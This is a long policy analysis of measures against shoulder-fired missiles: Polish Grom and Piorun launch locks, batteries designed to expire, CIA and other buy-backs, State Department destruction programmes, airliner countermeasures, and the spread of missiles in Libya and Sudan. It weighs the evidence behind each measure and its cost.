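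That one sentence is nearly all that is public about the Grom lock. It doesn't cover how a soldier enters the code, whether the code changes, or what happens after a wrong entry. It also describes Groms in general, as of 2018, and doesn't expressly say that the missiles sold to Georgia eleven years earlier had codes. But the question was about those missiles, so the natural reading is that they did. The War Zone and Schroeder both read it that way, though Schroeder added "assuming these reports are true".

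Poland had also taken the other safeguards seriously. Officials from three Polish ministries visited Georgia in 2006 and 2007 to help its army prepare guarded storage that met the Wassenaar rules. After delivery, they checked the base at Senaki in western Georgia and found that it complied. In August 2008, Georgia and Russia went to war. Georgian soldiers fired many of the missiles, at least 26 stayed with the army, and others were abandoned on the battlefield. So at most 74 of the 100 were fired or lost, and nobody has published how many were fired and how many were lost.

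Poland told the investigators that Russian forces had taken the abandoned missiles. Georgia denied licensing any export of the three pieces, Ukraine confirmed that its forces did not use them, and Russia had not replied when the report came out. The pieces therefore most likely went from the Georgian battlefield to the Russian military and then to the fighters in eastern Ukraine, although nobody has documented the second transfer.

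Serial numbers made it possible to reconstruct this much, which shows how well tracing can work, but the answer came a decade after Georgia lost control of the missiles. If the codes worked, they were the only safeguard the missiles still had when they reached Ukraine.

### One tube without a missile

The other recovered tube had a battery coolant unit attached but held no missile. The War Zone read this as the remains of a launch and asked whether someone had bypassed the code. Conflict Armament Research lists only the parts and doesn't say that anyone fired the missile.

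A launch seems the most natural explanation, since the operator needs the battery coolant unit only just before firing. It is less clear who fired the missile. A Georgian soldier with the right code may have done so in 2008, when the army used many of its missiles, and someone may then have collected the empty tube along with usable equipment. In that case, the launch would not be evidence that the lock failed. Carrying a spent tube from Georgia to eastern Ukraine seems a little odd, but soldiers might keep one for training, or a captor might ship everything without sorting it.

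Alternatively, someone may have fired the missile in Ukraine. The fighters might have had the code, if Georgian troops left it with the weapons or a captured soldier revealed it. A Russian laboratory might have defeated the lock in the six or so years available. Or this missile may never have had a working code.

The tube with the missile inside is just as hard to interpret. Nobody had fired it since Georgia lost it, perhaps because the code worked, or perhaps because the tube lacked a battery coolant unit, without which no missile of this kind can fire. Whoever took a missile and a gripstock into a war zone presumably hoped to use them, so they may have had a way past the code or may never have heard of it.

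Inspecting the electronics might settle some of this, but the published findings cover only markings and origin. Neither the empty tube nor the full one proves whether the lock worked.

The sale does offer some evidence on whether a lock hampers the legal user. If the Georgian missiles had codes, any delay they caused did not stop an army with less than a year's experience of the weapon from firing many of them in a war that came without much warning.

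### A numbered key for the Piorun

Poland's current shoulder-fired missile, the Piorun, is an upgrade of the Grom with a longer range and better resistance to flares. Development ran from 2010 to 2015 and added, among other features, a revised method of authorising a launch. The manufacturer, Mesko, presents this feature as optional, writing on its product page, *PIORUN MANPADS*, that the launcher "can be equipped with an authorization system".

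Przemysław Kowalczuk, a member of Mesko's management board, went further when the United States ordered the missile. He told Defence24, in *Polish Piorun MANPADS Exported to US and Provided to Ukraine*, that the systems Mesko exports do have protection against unauthorised use, and that the manufacturer controls it tightly. The two statements are compatible if the lock is optional for the Polish army but standard on exports. "Tightly" could mean that Mesko issues every key itself, or only that it keeps the design secret.

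The most concrete description is in *Kyshenkovyy dovidnyk* (2024), a Ukrainian military pocket guide to infantry weapons. It lists an authorisation key, a small black cylinder, among the parts a soldier needs for a Piorun. The number on the key has to match the number of the missile. The guide lists no such key for the Stinger. This is only one short guide, and practice may vary between deliveries, but it is good evidence that at least some of the Pioruns in Ukraine arrived with a lock.

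A key for each missile has clear advantages over Protego's shared maintenance key. A lost key puts only one missile at risk, and a depot can store keys and missiles in different buildings, so looters who break into one get nothing they can fire. This protection is weaker at the front, because a soldier waiting for an aircraft needs both the key and the missile at hand, and whoever overruns the position will probably find them together. The guide mentions no expiry date or renewal. If there is none, a captured missile with its key will work for as long as its other parts do.

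The guide also undermines Tarr's idea of renewing permission through the friend-or-foe interrogator. It warns that Ukrainian troops do not use the friend-or-foe system with either the Stinger or the Piorun. A lock that depended on the interrogator would have forced them to carry and maintain equipment they had decided to do without, a much greater burden than carrying a small key.

Polish engineers are still working on authorisation. Agencja Uzbrojenia's *Lotniczy Zestaw Rakietowy PIORUN* describes a defence ministry project for a helicopter-launched version. It lists an "authorisation system (locking module)", located in the missile's guidance section, among the technologies the project needs to succeed. The module is listed beside the mechanism that releases the missile in its tube, so it may be partly or wholly a safety catch for carrying live missiles in flight. The ministry does not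 specify whom or what the module is supposed to lock out.

### Buyers have not been put off

Poland has delivered about 1,000 Pioruns to Ukraine, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures in Army Recognition's *Piorun GROM-M MANPADS*. Other users include the United States, Norway, Sweden, Belgium and the Baltic states. In August 2026 Poland, Norway, Lithuania and Latvia signed a framework agreement to buy more (Adamowski, *European allies team up to buy Polish portable anti-aircraft systems*, 2026). The deal is worth €1.9 billion (Notes from Poland, *Poland's Mesko signs €1.9bn deal to supply Piorun air-defence systems*, 2026). Lithuania and the Netherlands have since ordered Pioruns through SAFE, a European joint-purchasing scheme, with deliveries due until 2030 (Warsaw Business Journal, *Polish arms to make money on international sales*, 2026). If Kowalczuk's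 statement still holds, all of these exports will have the lock.

Even Georgia returned to Poland as a buyer, signing a contract for Pioruns to replace its remaining Groms, according to Defense Mirror's *Georgia Signs Contract with Poland for Piorun-M MANPADS Air Defense Missile Systems*.

This counts against the prediction that the first exporter to fit locks would lose customers to producers without them. But demand has been exceptional since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and most of the buyers are Poland's allies, who have little reason to fear that Warsaw would cut them off. The key also needs no renewal, so buyers don't depend on the supplier to keep using the missiles once they arrive. An importer might react differently to a lock like Protego, which the supplier has to reset every few weeks or months.

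Very little is public about captured Pioruns, and no well-documented case seems to have come out. But about 1,000 were sent to a long ground war, so Russian troops may well have captured some. Russia could then have studied the lock with a state's resources, and it would have little reason to publish what it learned.

### Schroeder's "last layer of defense"

Schroeder, who has tracked illicit missiles for two decades, told The War Zone that locks are "a critically important supplement" to export controls and secure storage. He argued that no system of controls is perfect, and that losing even one working missile could have dire consequences for air travel across a region. A lock therefore provides "a last layer of defense against unauthorized end-use". He hoped other manufacturers would learn from Poland, which by then had more than a decade of experience with locks on exported missiles.

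The export to Georgia was legal, and Polish officials helped prepare the storage and approved it after delivery. Less than a year later, a war ended those arrangements. Better guards or more frequent counts would hardly have helped, because the army guarding the missiles had to take them out of storage and fight with them. After that, only a safeguard inside the weapon could still limit misuse.

Schroeder made the argument conditional on the lock working as intended and on nobody being able to deceive or disable it. Neither Protego nor the Grom offers much evidence that a lock can meet this condition, because Protego may never have left American hands and no test of the Grom codes has been published. The record does show that a producer can put a lock on a missile derived from a Soviet design, sell it abroad and keep its customers, so the Wassenaar members can no longer plausibly claim that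 the technology is unavailable. Schroeder also knew of another lock for shoulder-fired missiles, which worked much like the permissive action links on nuclear weapons, but it is unclear whether anyone has put it into use.

Secrecy also limits what such locks can achieve. The public didn't know about the Grom codes for some fourteen years, and a lock can't deter black-market buyers who have never heard of it. Poland could have announced that the codes existed without revealing how they work, much as banks advertise that stolen notes will be covered in dye.

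Poland matched a code or key to each weapon, which may at least have forced thieves to defeat every lock separately. Whether it did depends on how much opening one missile helps with opening the next. Mesko and the Russian military are best placed to know.

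## Missiles that expire, by design or by age

The key for Poland's Piorun apparently never expires, but a missile part could be designed to wear out, which would limit how long a stolen missile stays usable. The obvious candidate is the battery coolant unit (the battery, for short), because no missile can fire without one and armies already treat it as a consumable.

Once operators activate a battery, they have to replace it even if they don't fire the missile. A group can therefore run short of batteries while it still has missiles, as Ashkenazi, Amuzu and colleagues (2013) point out in *MANPADS: A Terrorist Threat to Civilian Aviation?*, a survey from the Bonn International Center for Conversion.

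### A battery with a set lifetime

In the Small Arms Survey briefing, Tarr calls a limited-life battery an attractive alternative to an electronic lock. The manufacturer could add a timer, or use seals and materials that degrade at a known rate. After one to five years, the battery unit would stop producing power or would have lost the argon gas that cools the seeker. Tarr considers this fairly simple engineering, although the unit would also need protection against tampering.

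The army would replace each expired battery with a new one, so it would need a steady supply of batteries but no codes or reset equipment. Manufacturers could also sell expiring batteries for missiles already in service, whereas a built-in lock would only work for new missiles. But the older batteries would remain in depots and on the black market.

The battery's lifetime can't be very short, because it starts at the factory. If it takes two years to make, sell and deliver a five-year battery, the army gets three years of use from it. A stolen battery would then have 18 months left on average, far longer than a code lasts when it is renewed every week or month. Tarr therefore thought it might be more convenient to set the expiry date electronically, closer to the troops. That would bring back the equipment and procedures that the battery was meant to avoid.

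Buyers may also object to short-lived batteries. Tarr doubted that manufacturers or purchasers would accept a missile with a deliberately short shelf life. He was writing about rocket fuel or explosive that degrades and ruins the whole missile, whereas an expired battery can be replaced. But ordinary batteries of this type can last 25 years or more, and in 25 years an army would go through five five-year batteries for each one it needs now. A supplier could also stop delivering replacements during a war, just as it could refuse to renew a code.

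### A handshake between battery and gripstock

An expiring battery achieves little if the holder can power the missile some other way. Tarr proposes an electronic handshake, a check that lets a gripstock work only with a specific set of batteries. The gripstock would reject both improvised power supplies and older batteries without an expiry date.

The handshake needs a new connector and changes to the gripstock's electronics, so the design loses much of its simplicity. Thieves who took a gripstock along with its matching batteries would still have a working weapon until the batteries expired.

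Such a check would protect newer missiles better than old ones. One expert told Ashkenazi and colleagues that improvised gripstocks for first-generation missiles had turned up in Afghanistan. Later heat-seeking models rely much more on the gripstock's electronics and, according to the Bonn survey, are very unlikely to fire without a real one. Tarr concluded that a time-limited battery would not be a viable control without such a check, because armed groups had already found ways around the original battery.

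### Old batteries last longer than expected

Old missiles offer a rough test of expiry as a use control. Published estimates of the shelf life of the Strela-2M, a first-generation Soviet missile, range from 10 to 22 years. But shelf life is only how long the manufacturer vouches for a missile, and some missiles work for much longer.

In 2019 Colin King, a bomb-disposal specialist, examined Strela-2M missiles dating from 1971 that Peru's armed forces had kept in basic storage without maintenance. King told Schroeder that they were still fully functional. All the batteries his team tested gave the correct voltage for at least 15 minutes, far longer than a launch takes. International experts who tested decades-old Strela-2M parts in Libya in 2013 also found some that still worked.

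Drew Prater, a former US bomb-disposal technician, inspected about three dozen missiles in South Asia in 2006 and saw no noticeable decay, even on X-rays. He told Schroeder that a missile from the 1970s was highly likely to work after decades in a climate-controlled depot. He thought it was still likely, or at least possible, that one would work after that long in an arms cache or an ordinary building. Moisture, sunlight and rough transport damage missiles, but nobody knows what share of looted ones they have ruined.

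Ashkenazi and colleagues note that people thought the battery would be the weak point of these systems, but it proved "far more durable than expected". In the same survey, they recommend that manufacturers build in planned degradation. This would be needed because batteries that age this slowly won't expire on time by themselves.

In a more recent example, from mid-2023, an officer of the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, posed for pictures in Khartoum with an HN-5, a Chinese version of the Strela-2M. According to Schroeder, its battery dated from 1987 and its gripstock from 1989. Missiles can still work at that age, though faults become more likely. The officer didn't fire the missile in the pictures, so they prove only that the parts were still in circulation.

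### Improvised batteries for first-generation missiles

Many of the old missiles that armed groups held in Libya and Syria had dead batteries or none. Some groups made working replacements. In 2015, Tarr knew of such replacements only for Strela-2-type missiles, whose seekers need no coolant.

Later evidence fits this pattern. Schroeder's 2024 survey includes photographs of armed groups launching Strela-2-type missiles in Gaza and Iraq between 2020 and 2023. All but one of the missiles had an improvised battery. The groups may have had no working factory batteries left, or the improvised ones may have lasted longer. Schroeder reports no improvised battery on a missile with a cooled seeker. In Sudan, a photograph taken after an attack in 2024 shows a spent tube from an FN-16, an advanced Chinese missile, with its factory battery still attached.

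This suggests that an expiry date would be harder to get around on newer missiles, because a substitute for the battery has to provide cooling as well as power. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because groups with advanced missiles have often received them from a government, presumably with working batteries, and so have had less reason to improvise. More people would try to make substitutes if every battery expired after two years.

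### Why missiles failed in Syria

Syrian rebels had a lot of trouble with their missiles. War reporter C. J. Chivers collected their accounts in *The Risky Missile Systems That Syria's Rebels Believe They Need* (2013), a post on the New York Times blog At War. Sometimes the battery failed to power the missile, so the operator couldn't acquire a target. In other cases the propellant didn't ignite and the missile fell to the ground.

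One commander said his fighters had captured as many as 50 Strela-2-type missiles at a government base near Aleppo in late 2012, and almost none had worked. They had more success with the Igla-1, a later Soviet model, although four failed to fire before a fifth launched and hit an aircraft.

Age can't explain all of the failures. Rebels also complained about the FN-6, a modern Chinese missile that Qatar had reportedly supplied. One group received four that wouldn't fire. Another received seven, and the first two it launched flew only a short distance. Schroeder quotes a commander who said some had exploded, killing or wounding six of his men. At least one FN-6 gripstock in Syria dated from 2007, so these weapons were probably only a few years old. Chivers suspected that someone had sold Qatar faulty weapons.

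Rebels in Idlib showed At War the empty tube of an Igla-1 made in 1990 and said the missile had brought down a jet. If so, a missile about 23 years old worked in a war where much newer ones failed.

No one can calculate a failure rate from these accounts, as Chivers acknowledged. Faults may be concentrated in particular batches, and groups whose missiles worked had less reason to complain. But the accounts show that dozens of missiles failed and that the rebels kept using the rest. A commander with several missiles and aircraft overhead every day can tolerate four failures before a hit.

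### The Mombasa missiles missed, but they had not expired

Both missiles that missed the airliner at Mombasa in 2002 left their tubes, so their power supply and launch motors must still have worked after 24 years. A missile with an expired battery would never have launched.

The aircraft, Arkia flight 582, had 271 people on board, and the pilot saw a flash of light on its left side. Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Boeing 757-3E7 4X-BAW, Thursday 28 November 2002* reports that the aircraft was undamaged and identifies the weapon as a Strela-2. BBC News' *Kenyan police find Mombasa missiles* (2002) reports that police later recovered both missiles from farmland, one of them "still live", which presumably means its warhead hadn't exploded. Stingers are built to destroy themselves after a set time in flight. If the Strela-2 is built to do the same, the live missile may have had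 a faulty part, though the fault didn't stop it from flying.

Even a new Strela-2 often misses. Ashkenazi and colleagues cite hit probabilities of 19 to 25 per cent for the Strela-2 and its successor, the Strela-2M. They warn that the conditions behind such figures are often unclear, and an airliner is an easier target than a fighter jet. If the figures are right and the shots are independent, two fully working missiles would both miss 56 to 66 per cent of the time, so the missiles fired at Mombasa could both have missed without being faulty.

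Age may still have contributed. As rocket fuel degrades, it burns less evenly, which makes a missile harder to steer. An old missile can therefore launch normally but fly badly, which from a distance looks the same as a poor or unlucky shot.

A year later, attackers in Baghdad fired a first-generation Strela-2M and a second-generation Strela-3 at a cargo plane. Schroeder reports that the older model hit the plane, which caught fire. Airport security planners could not have relied on the age of the design to protect aircraft.

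A battery that expired after five years would have made both attacks harder. The Mombasa missiles reached Kenya from Yemen through Somalia, according to a UN panel quoted in Arab News' *Lawless Somalia Remains Terror Threat*. Whoever moved them would also have needed fresh batteries. But these were first-generation missiles, and other groups later improvised replacement batteries for that kind, so an expiry date might only have delayed the attackers.

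Batteries with a short life might have made more difference in Mogadishu in March 2007, when two Igla missiles brought down a cargo plane and killed all 11 crew members. The Igla is a third-generation missile with a cooled seeker. The Federation of American Scientists' *Missile Watch* reports that investigators traced another Igla found in Somalia to a batch that Russia made in 1995 and shipped to Eritrea that year. If the missiles used in the attack came from that batch, they were about 12 years old. Five-year batteries delivered with them would have expired around 2000, so the attackers would have needed a supplier with newer ones.

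### Fewer successful shots and a need for fresh batteries

Expiry would make a small attack less dangerous even if some expired missiles still worked. If only one in five could be made to work, and those hit as often as the Strela-2 figures suggest, two attackers with one missile each would have a 7 to 10 per cent chance of at least one hit, compared with 34 to 44 per cent if both missiles worked. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often an expired missile would work. But a militia with 50 missiles could make up for most of the failures by trying again.

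Uncertainty about which missiles work also has drawbacks. Airlines and air forces can't tell an expired missile from a working one, so they would have to treat both as threats. Ashkenazi and colleagues suggest that some armed groups value missiles more for the prestige of displaying them than for firing them. An expired missile would give those groups the same prestige.

The need for fresh batteries gives a supplier some influence over a group after delivering the missiles. In 2013 some US officials were considering a scheme that relied on this need, according to At War. Vetted Syrian rebels would receive a few missiles, then get more missiles and batteries only after returning each spent tube and battery with evidence of how they had used them. A group that broke with its supplier could still use its unfired missiles for decades if they had ordinary batteries, but only for months if they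 had one-year batteries, unless it found a substitute or another government willing to supply it.

An expiring battery would limit when a missile works but, unlike Protego, not where it works. A missile smuggled to another country in its first month would be as dangerous to an airliner there as any other missile.

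## Buying back and destroying missiles, from Afghanistan to Sudan

The Stingers that the CIA gave Afghan fighters in the 1980s had no lock or expiry date. Hundreds remained when Soviet troops withdrew in 1989, and getting them back was the surest way to keep them from terrorists. The CIA began buying them in 1990, in an operation called Missing in Action Stinger. Official accounts were still classified in 2007. The published figures come from journalists, former officials and congressional researchers, who disagree on most details.

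### How many Stingers the CIA handed out

The Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan* (2011) puts the number of missiles delivered at about 2,000. A 2001 Slate article counts 1,000, with 300 arriving in 1986 and 700 in 1987. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2001) also gives 1,000 and adds that about 500 were left in 1989.

The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the rebels' reported success, though it looks more exact. Most accounts credit the Stingers with shooting down about 270 Soviet aircraft. If the rebels had used up only 500 missiles by 1989, more than half must have brought down an aircraft. The hit rate would have to be even higher, because Iran and Pakistan had taken some of the 500. If the CIA delivered 2,000 and about 700 survived the war, roughly one in five hit. So either the CIA delivered more than 1,000 missiles or the count of aircraft is too high. An inflated count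 is at least as likely, since the rebels and their backers both had reason to exaggerate.

Estimates of the missing missiles differ partly because they refer to different years. Schroeder reported in 2007 that as many as 600 were still unrecovered in 1996. That is compatible with StrategyPage's 500 if the larger number includes missiles that had already left the country. By 2001 the usual estimate was 200 to 300, and later estimates were below 100. No documented recovery is large enough to explain the drop after 1996. Fighters may have fired some missiles or sold them abroad, but the estimates may also have been little more than guesses. One analyst told RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, that even the CIA probably didn't know how many were still in service.

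Sources disagree about how Iran got Stingers and how many it got. According to the Congressional Research Service, Iran bought 16 in 1987 and fired one at American helicopters in the Persian Gulf. According to Slate, Iranian Revolutionary Guards ambushed a rebel convoy and took several dozen.

### What the CIA paid

The total cost is easier to reconcile. The United States reportedly spent about $10 million on the buy-back in 1992, and the New York Times reported in July 1993 that the CIA would spend another $55 million. These add up to the $65 million that Slate gives for the whole programme, about twice what the original 1,000 missiles cost.

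By March 1994 the CIA had recovered only 50 or 100 Stingers, according to the Washington Post. If the first $10 million paid for them, each cost between $100,000 and $200,000, the same range Slate reports. The match may be partly luck, since the CIA could have spent some of the second budget by then. *26 stingers retrieved 200 still missing*, in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, gives a much lower price for the early 1990s, $65,000 including the middleman's commission. Iran and North Korea were bidding for the same missiles, so this could be what the CIA paid before competition pushed the price up.

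The CIA's offers also raised the black-market price of Stingers. Alan Kuperman, who wrote a history of the Stinger transfer, told Slate that sellers could use the money to buy cheaper anti-aircraft missiles. A rebel commander who sold a Stinger could therefore end up with more missiles than before.

Buying resumed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Dawn reported 26 Stingers recovered at $120,000 each, and the Afghan government handed over "dozens" in February 2002. By January 2005 Afghan intelligence was reportedly paying $150,000 each. Nobody has published a total for the whole period. At $100,000 to $200,000 each, $65 million would have bought 325 to 650 missiles, but there is no sign that the CIA recovered close to 650. A former intelligence officer called the effort an abysmal failure.

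Some of the missing Stingers may have been fired at aircraft. India blamed one for the loss of a military helicopter over Kashmir in 1999, and UN investigators suspected that one had shot down an Italian supply plane in the early 1990s. American pilots reported in 2001 that the Taliban had fired several at them and missed.

### Why a buy-back worked in Somalia

The United States did much better in Somalia. In 1998 Eritrea gave about 43 missiles to Hussein Aideed, a Somali warlord. In 2003 American operatives recovered 41 of them for a reported $500,000 in cash. That is about $12,000 each, roughly a tenth of the price in Afghanistan.

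Schroeder attributes the difference to circumstances. Aideed still held most of the missiles, and he no longer needed them because he had signed a truce with Ethiopia in 1999. In Afghanistan, the CIA had dealt with many separate groups and kept its distance from the front so that it could deny involvement. The Stinger had also become a status symbol, and the rebels were still fighting the Afghan air force when the buyback began.

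But even the Somali operation may have come too late. UN investigators thought the missiles fired at the Israeli airliner in Mombasa in 2002 might have been ones Aideed had sold in Mogadishu before the American offer. They also traced those missiles to Yemen, so Aideed's sale is only one possible source.

Starting in 2003, American troops in Iraq offered $500 for a missile and $250 for a launcher. As many as 4,000 missiles had gone missing from Iraqi stocks, according to the Arms Control Association. Schroeder found reports of at least 300 recovered, less than a tenth of that estimate, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Iraq's Looted Arms Depots* also gives a figure of several hundred. The total is classified. The price was low, and insurgents facing American aircraft had strong reason to keep their missiles.

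A buy-back therefore works best when a single holder has the missiles and has stopped fighting. A lock with an expiring code would be most useful when missiles have scattered among people who won't sell. The Afghan Stingers would have been a good test of such a lock if the CIA had been able to fit one.

### Mombasa and the destruction programme

Before 2002, governments had dealt with shoulder-fired missiles only intermittently. The United States controlled its own exports strictly in the 1970s and refused Stingers to Jordan and Saudi Arabia for fear that terrorists would get them, even as the CIA was giving them to the Afghans. After TWA Flight 800 crashed off New York in 1996, President Clinton set up a commission on aviation security. The commission's findings covered shoulder-fired missiles only as a side issue, but still led to the negotiations that produced the Wassenaar rules of 2000.

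The attack at Mombasa turned this modest effort into a campaign. Within weeks the US government had an inter-agency task force and a three-part strategy, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A year later, television pictures of the burning cargo plane over Baghdad added to the pressure to act. The Small Arms Survey (2004) thought much of the discussion at the time exaggerated how important these missiles had been until then, but credited it with prompting overdue action.

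Most of the work was destroying missiles that governments no longer needed. VOA, the US government broadcaster, said in an editorial that old missiles are of little use against modern military aircraft but are prized by smugglers and terrorists. Nicaragua had 2,000 Soviet missiles and no potential enemy with more than a handful of working attack aircraft. Ukraine had thousands, left over from when it was the main Soviet supply depot for any war in the west. In Liberia, American officials found 38 missiles in the presidential compound of Charles Taylor, who had just lost power, and four more the next day in an unguarded shed.

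The US State Department paid for most of the work. Its programme spent less than $50 million in its first five years and destroyed nearly a million small arms as well as the missiles. Even if all the money had gone on missiles, destroying each one would have cost less than $2,400, a small fraction of the price of a Stinger in Afghanistan. The department and its partners also paid for better fences, lighting and staff training at depots, and for full inventories of their contents.

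Many governments refused. Some saw the missiles as essential to their air defence or hoped to sell them, and others suspected the Americans would use visits to gather intelligence. US law barred aid to Iran, North Korea and Syria. In late 2004, Nicaragua's parliament gave itself the power to block further destruction, which halted the programme there for years. In Bolivia, American operatives and local officials secretly flew about 28 missiles to the United States, where technicians took them apart and sent back the pieces. The Bolivian government had not approved this, and the country's next president, Evo Morales, promised to punish the officials and expel American military advisers.

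### Counting destroyed missiles

Inspectors can fairly easily check that a particular missile is gone by comparing its serial number with a list and watching workers cut it up or blow it up. Checking that a government has declared all its missiles is much harder, as the shed in Liberia showed.

The public record contains totals but little about how officials verify them. The U.S. State Department's 2008 fact sheet, *United States Efforts to Protect International Aviation from Man-Portable Air Defense Systems*, names the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency as a partner but describes no inspections. The department's annual report, *To Walk the Earth in Safety*, refers in general terms to "rigorous monitoring and evaluation" of its projects.

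In early 2007 the usual figure for missiles destroyed was 29,000, but Schroeder found that this included 8,000 that governments had only promised to destroy. That left about 21,000, which is consistent with the fact sheet's figure of over 24,000, in 22 countries, by January 2008. By the summer of 2011 the total was more than 32,500 in over 30 countries, according to a State Department report summarised by NBAA (2011), the American business aviation association. The department's 2017 report gave a total of over 39,000.

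The pace of destruction had slowed, presumably because the programme dealt with the largest and most willing owners first. It destroyed nearly 5,000 missiles a year up to January 2008, about 2,400 a year from then until 2011, and little more than 1,000 a year after that.

The latest total, from the report for the 2023 fiscal year, is more than 43,000. It can't be compared directly with the earlier totals, because it includes anti-tank missiles and starts in 2006 instead of 2003. James Madison University, which helps produce the report, has announced that the 2024 edition will not appear because of cuts to foreign aid.

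### Why the United States didn't equip its airliners

After Mombasa, the US government also considered fitting airliners with lasers that throw a missile off course. RAND (2005) estimated that installing these systems on 6,800 American airliners would cost $11 billion, and running them would cost up to $2.1 billion a year. It advised against installing them yet. CNN Money (2005) reported RAND's total as about $40 billion over 20 years.

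RAND estimated that each aircraft lost would cost the country about $1 billion directly, and that wider losses could reach $15 billion if air travel then stopped for a week. On those figures, the defences would have had to prevent two or three of the worst attacks in 20 years to pay for themselves. RAND also warned that terrorists could find ways around whatever the airlines installed.

The Department of Homeland Security later estimated a cost of $43 billion for a little over half as many aircraft, twice as much per aircraft as RAND's total. In 2006 the department had put the running cost at $365 per flight and saw a "moderate to high" risk that the prototypes would hurt airlines' business.

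For 2007, Congress approved $40 million for the tests, nearly ten times what the administration had requested, which brought the total to $270 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Appropriates $40 Million for DHS Counter-MANPADS Program*. Magnuson reported in *Shot down* that the Obama administration asked for no more money in its 2010 budget. Costin (2011) wrote that opinion outside Israel had by then moved away from equipping airliners. Israel still planned to fit a laser system to all the planes of three airlines, including Arkia, whose aircraft had been the target at Mombasa.

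The $43 billion would have paid for the first five years of the destruction programme more than 800 times over. Defences would have protected only the aircraft that carried them, whereas each destroyed missile makes all aircraft slightly safer. The lasers also do nothing against missiles that follow a beam aimed by the operator. *Man-Portable Air Defence Systems (MANPADS)* (2026), from the international federations of pilots (IFALPA) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA), still calls preventing proliferation "the most effective countermeasure".

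### Libya's missiles after 2011

The destruction programme depended on governments that agreed to take part, and a government's collapse could undo years of work. When rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in Libya in 2011, looters emptied his depots. *MANPADS on the Loose* (Roach and Zuckerman, 2012), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, estimated that about 10,000 of the missiles were still unaccounted for in November 2012. That is nearly a third of the number the American programme had destroyed worldwide by 2011, and more than the 6,000 or so that US analysts thought were on the black market worldwide in 2004.

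Armed groups did not necessarily have all the missiles that were unaccounted for. The war had probably destroyed some, and militias allied with the new authorities may have held others. Still, the recovery effort faced much the same difficulties as the one in Afghanistan, with many holders and no strong government to deal with. The American task force had worked since early 2011 on securing borders and tracking missing missiles, first for Libya and then for Syria too. It was trying to stop the missiles from travelling further, a more modest aim than collecting them.

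### Eighteen years without a successful attack

Despite Libya, no attack with a shoulder-fired missile has brought down or hit a civil aircraft since around 2008. Schroeder counted 18 years without a success as of June 2026. (The Malaysian airliner lost over Ukraine in 2014 was hit by a much larger missile, fired from a vehicle.)

The published totals can give the opposite impression. In 2011 the State Department counted more than 40 civil aircraft hit since 1975, and it now counts over 60 since 1970. There were no new successful attacks in between to explain the rise, so the department must have started counting more kinds of incidents or earlier ones.

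Luck is unlikely to explain such a long gap. The sixty hits in the four decades before 2008 average about one and a half a year. Even if the rate had already fallen to one every five years, 18 years without a hit would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. The cause of the change is much harder to identify.

The case for the destruction programme rests mainly on timing, and Schroeder writes only that the decline "coincided" with the international campaign. The 32,500 missiles destroyed by 2011 equalled only 4 to 7 per cent of the 500,000 to 750,000 thought to remain in the world. Which missiles were destroyed matters more than how many, because a few thousand in unguarded sheds are a greater danger than hundreds of thousands in well-run depots, and the programme targeted the badly guarded ones.

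Most of the attacks happened in Africa, but over two thirds of the missiles destroyed with American help, including anti-tank missiles, were in the OSCE's area, which is mostly Europe and Central Asia, according to the Arms Control Association. Destroying them may still have reduced attacks in Africa, because European stocks did supply African wars. Bulgarian missiles, for example, reached Angola. But the biggest leaks after 2002 came from Iraq and Libya, where the programme had not removed the stocks in time.

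Sudan's history suggests that attacks can stop without any such programme. During the civil war that began in 1983, rebels of the Sudan People's Liberation Army shot down several civilian planes with first-generation missiles and killed 77 people, 60 of them on a single flight in August 1986. The last documented successful attack in the country was in 1989, more than a decade before the campaign. The war went on until 2005, and armed groups in Sudan still had some missiles afterwards.

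There is some better evidence for export controls. Schroeder's 2024 survey found no missiles made by Western states outside government control in the Middle East and North Africa between 2015 and 2023. He took this as a sign that those states' export controls and depot security remained robust. In the 1980s, by contrast, Stingers were turning up across the region. The finding doesn't cover Ukraine, where Russian-backed fighters had obtained Polish Groms. Western controls also can't explain why groups with plenty of Russian and Chinese missiles have spared airliners too.

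Airport security probably explains little. A person with an old Strela-2 could reach aircraft around Los Angeles airport from anywhere in an area of 2,250 square kilometres, a little less than Luxembourg. For the more modern Igla, the area is about 12,000 square kilometres. Guards can watch the most obvious places near a runway, which might deter an amateur, but no police force can patrol the whole area.

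Ageing can't be the main reason either. Dead batteries have spoiled some launches, but decades-old missiles still worked in Gaza and Iraq, and armed groups now have many newer ones.

The remaining explanation is the groups' own choices. Most groups with missiles are fighting an air force and want to shoot at its jets, helicopters and drones. Firing a missile at an airliner would leave them one fewer for that fight, and they could lose their foreign sponsor over the attack. Groups willing to attack an airliner, such as al-Qaeda in 2002, have mostly had trouble getting good missiles. Schroeder notes that few groups outside the Middle East and North Africa, even rich ones like drug cartels, have acquired advanced missiles.

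The explanation that best fits the years after 2011 is that armed groups chose other targets, since the supply of loose missiles jumped without a similar rise in successful attacks on airliners. Destruction and export controls may well have helped too, by keeping missiles from the few groups that would have fired them at airliners. If both explanations are right, the long quiet period depends partly on the intentions of armed groups, which can change much faster than the number of missiles.

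### The missiles in Sudan since 2023

Sudan's current war shows how many shoulder-fired missiles still reach armed groups. Since fighting began in April 2023, the Rapid Support Forces have appeared in photographs and videos with eight models, five of them advanced. No other armed group in the region has as many documented models, and Hezbollah in Lebanon is the only other one with more than four.

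The collection ranges from the first-generation Strela-2 to the Chinese FN-16, which nobody had documented outside government control before. The FN-16 has a better seeker than its predecessor, the FN-6, and a range of 6 kilometres. In October 2023 the group posted a video of a government plane being shot down over South Darfur. UN investigators thought the weapon was probably an old Strela type, but Schroeder identified the launch tube as an FN-16's.

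Some of the group's missiles came from the army it is fighting. A video from July 2023 shows a captured depot in Khartoum with dusty launch tubes for an FN-6 and several Strela-type missiles. No gripstocks or batteries are visible, so the army may have stored them separately, as the Wassenaar rules advise. If it did, the looters needed to find those parts before they could fire the missiles.

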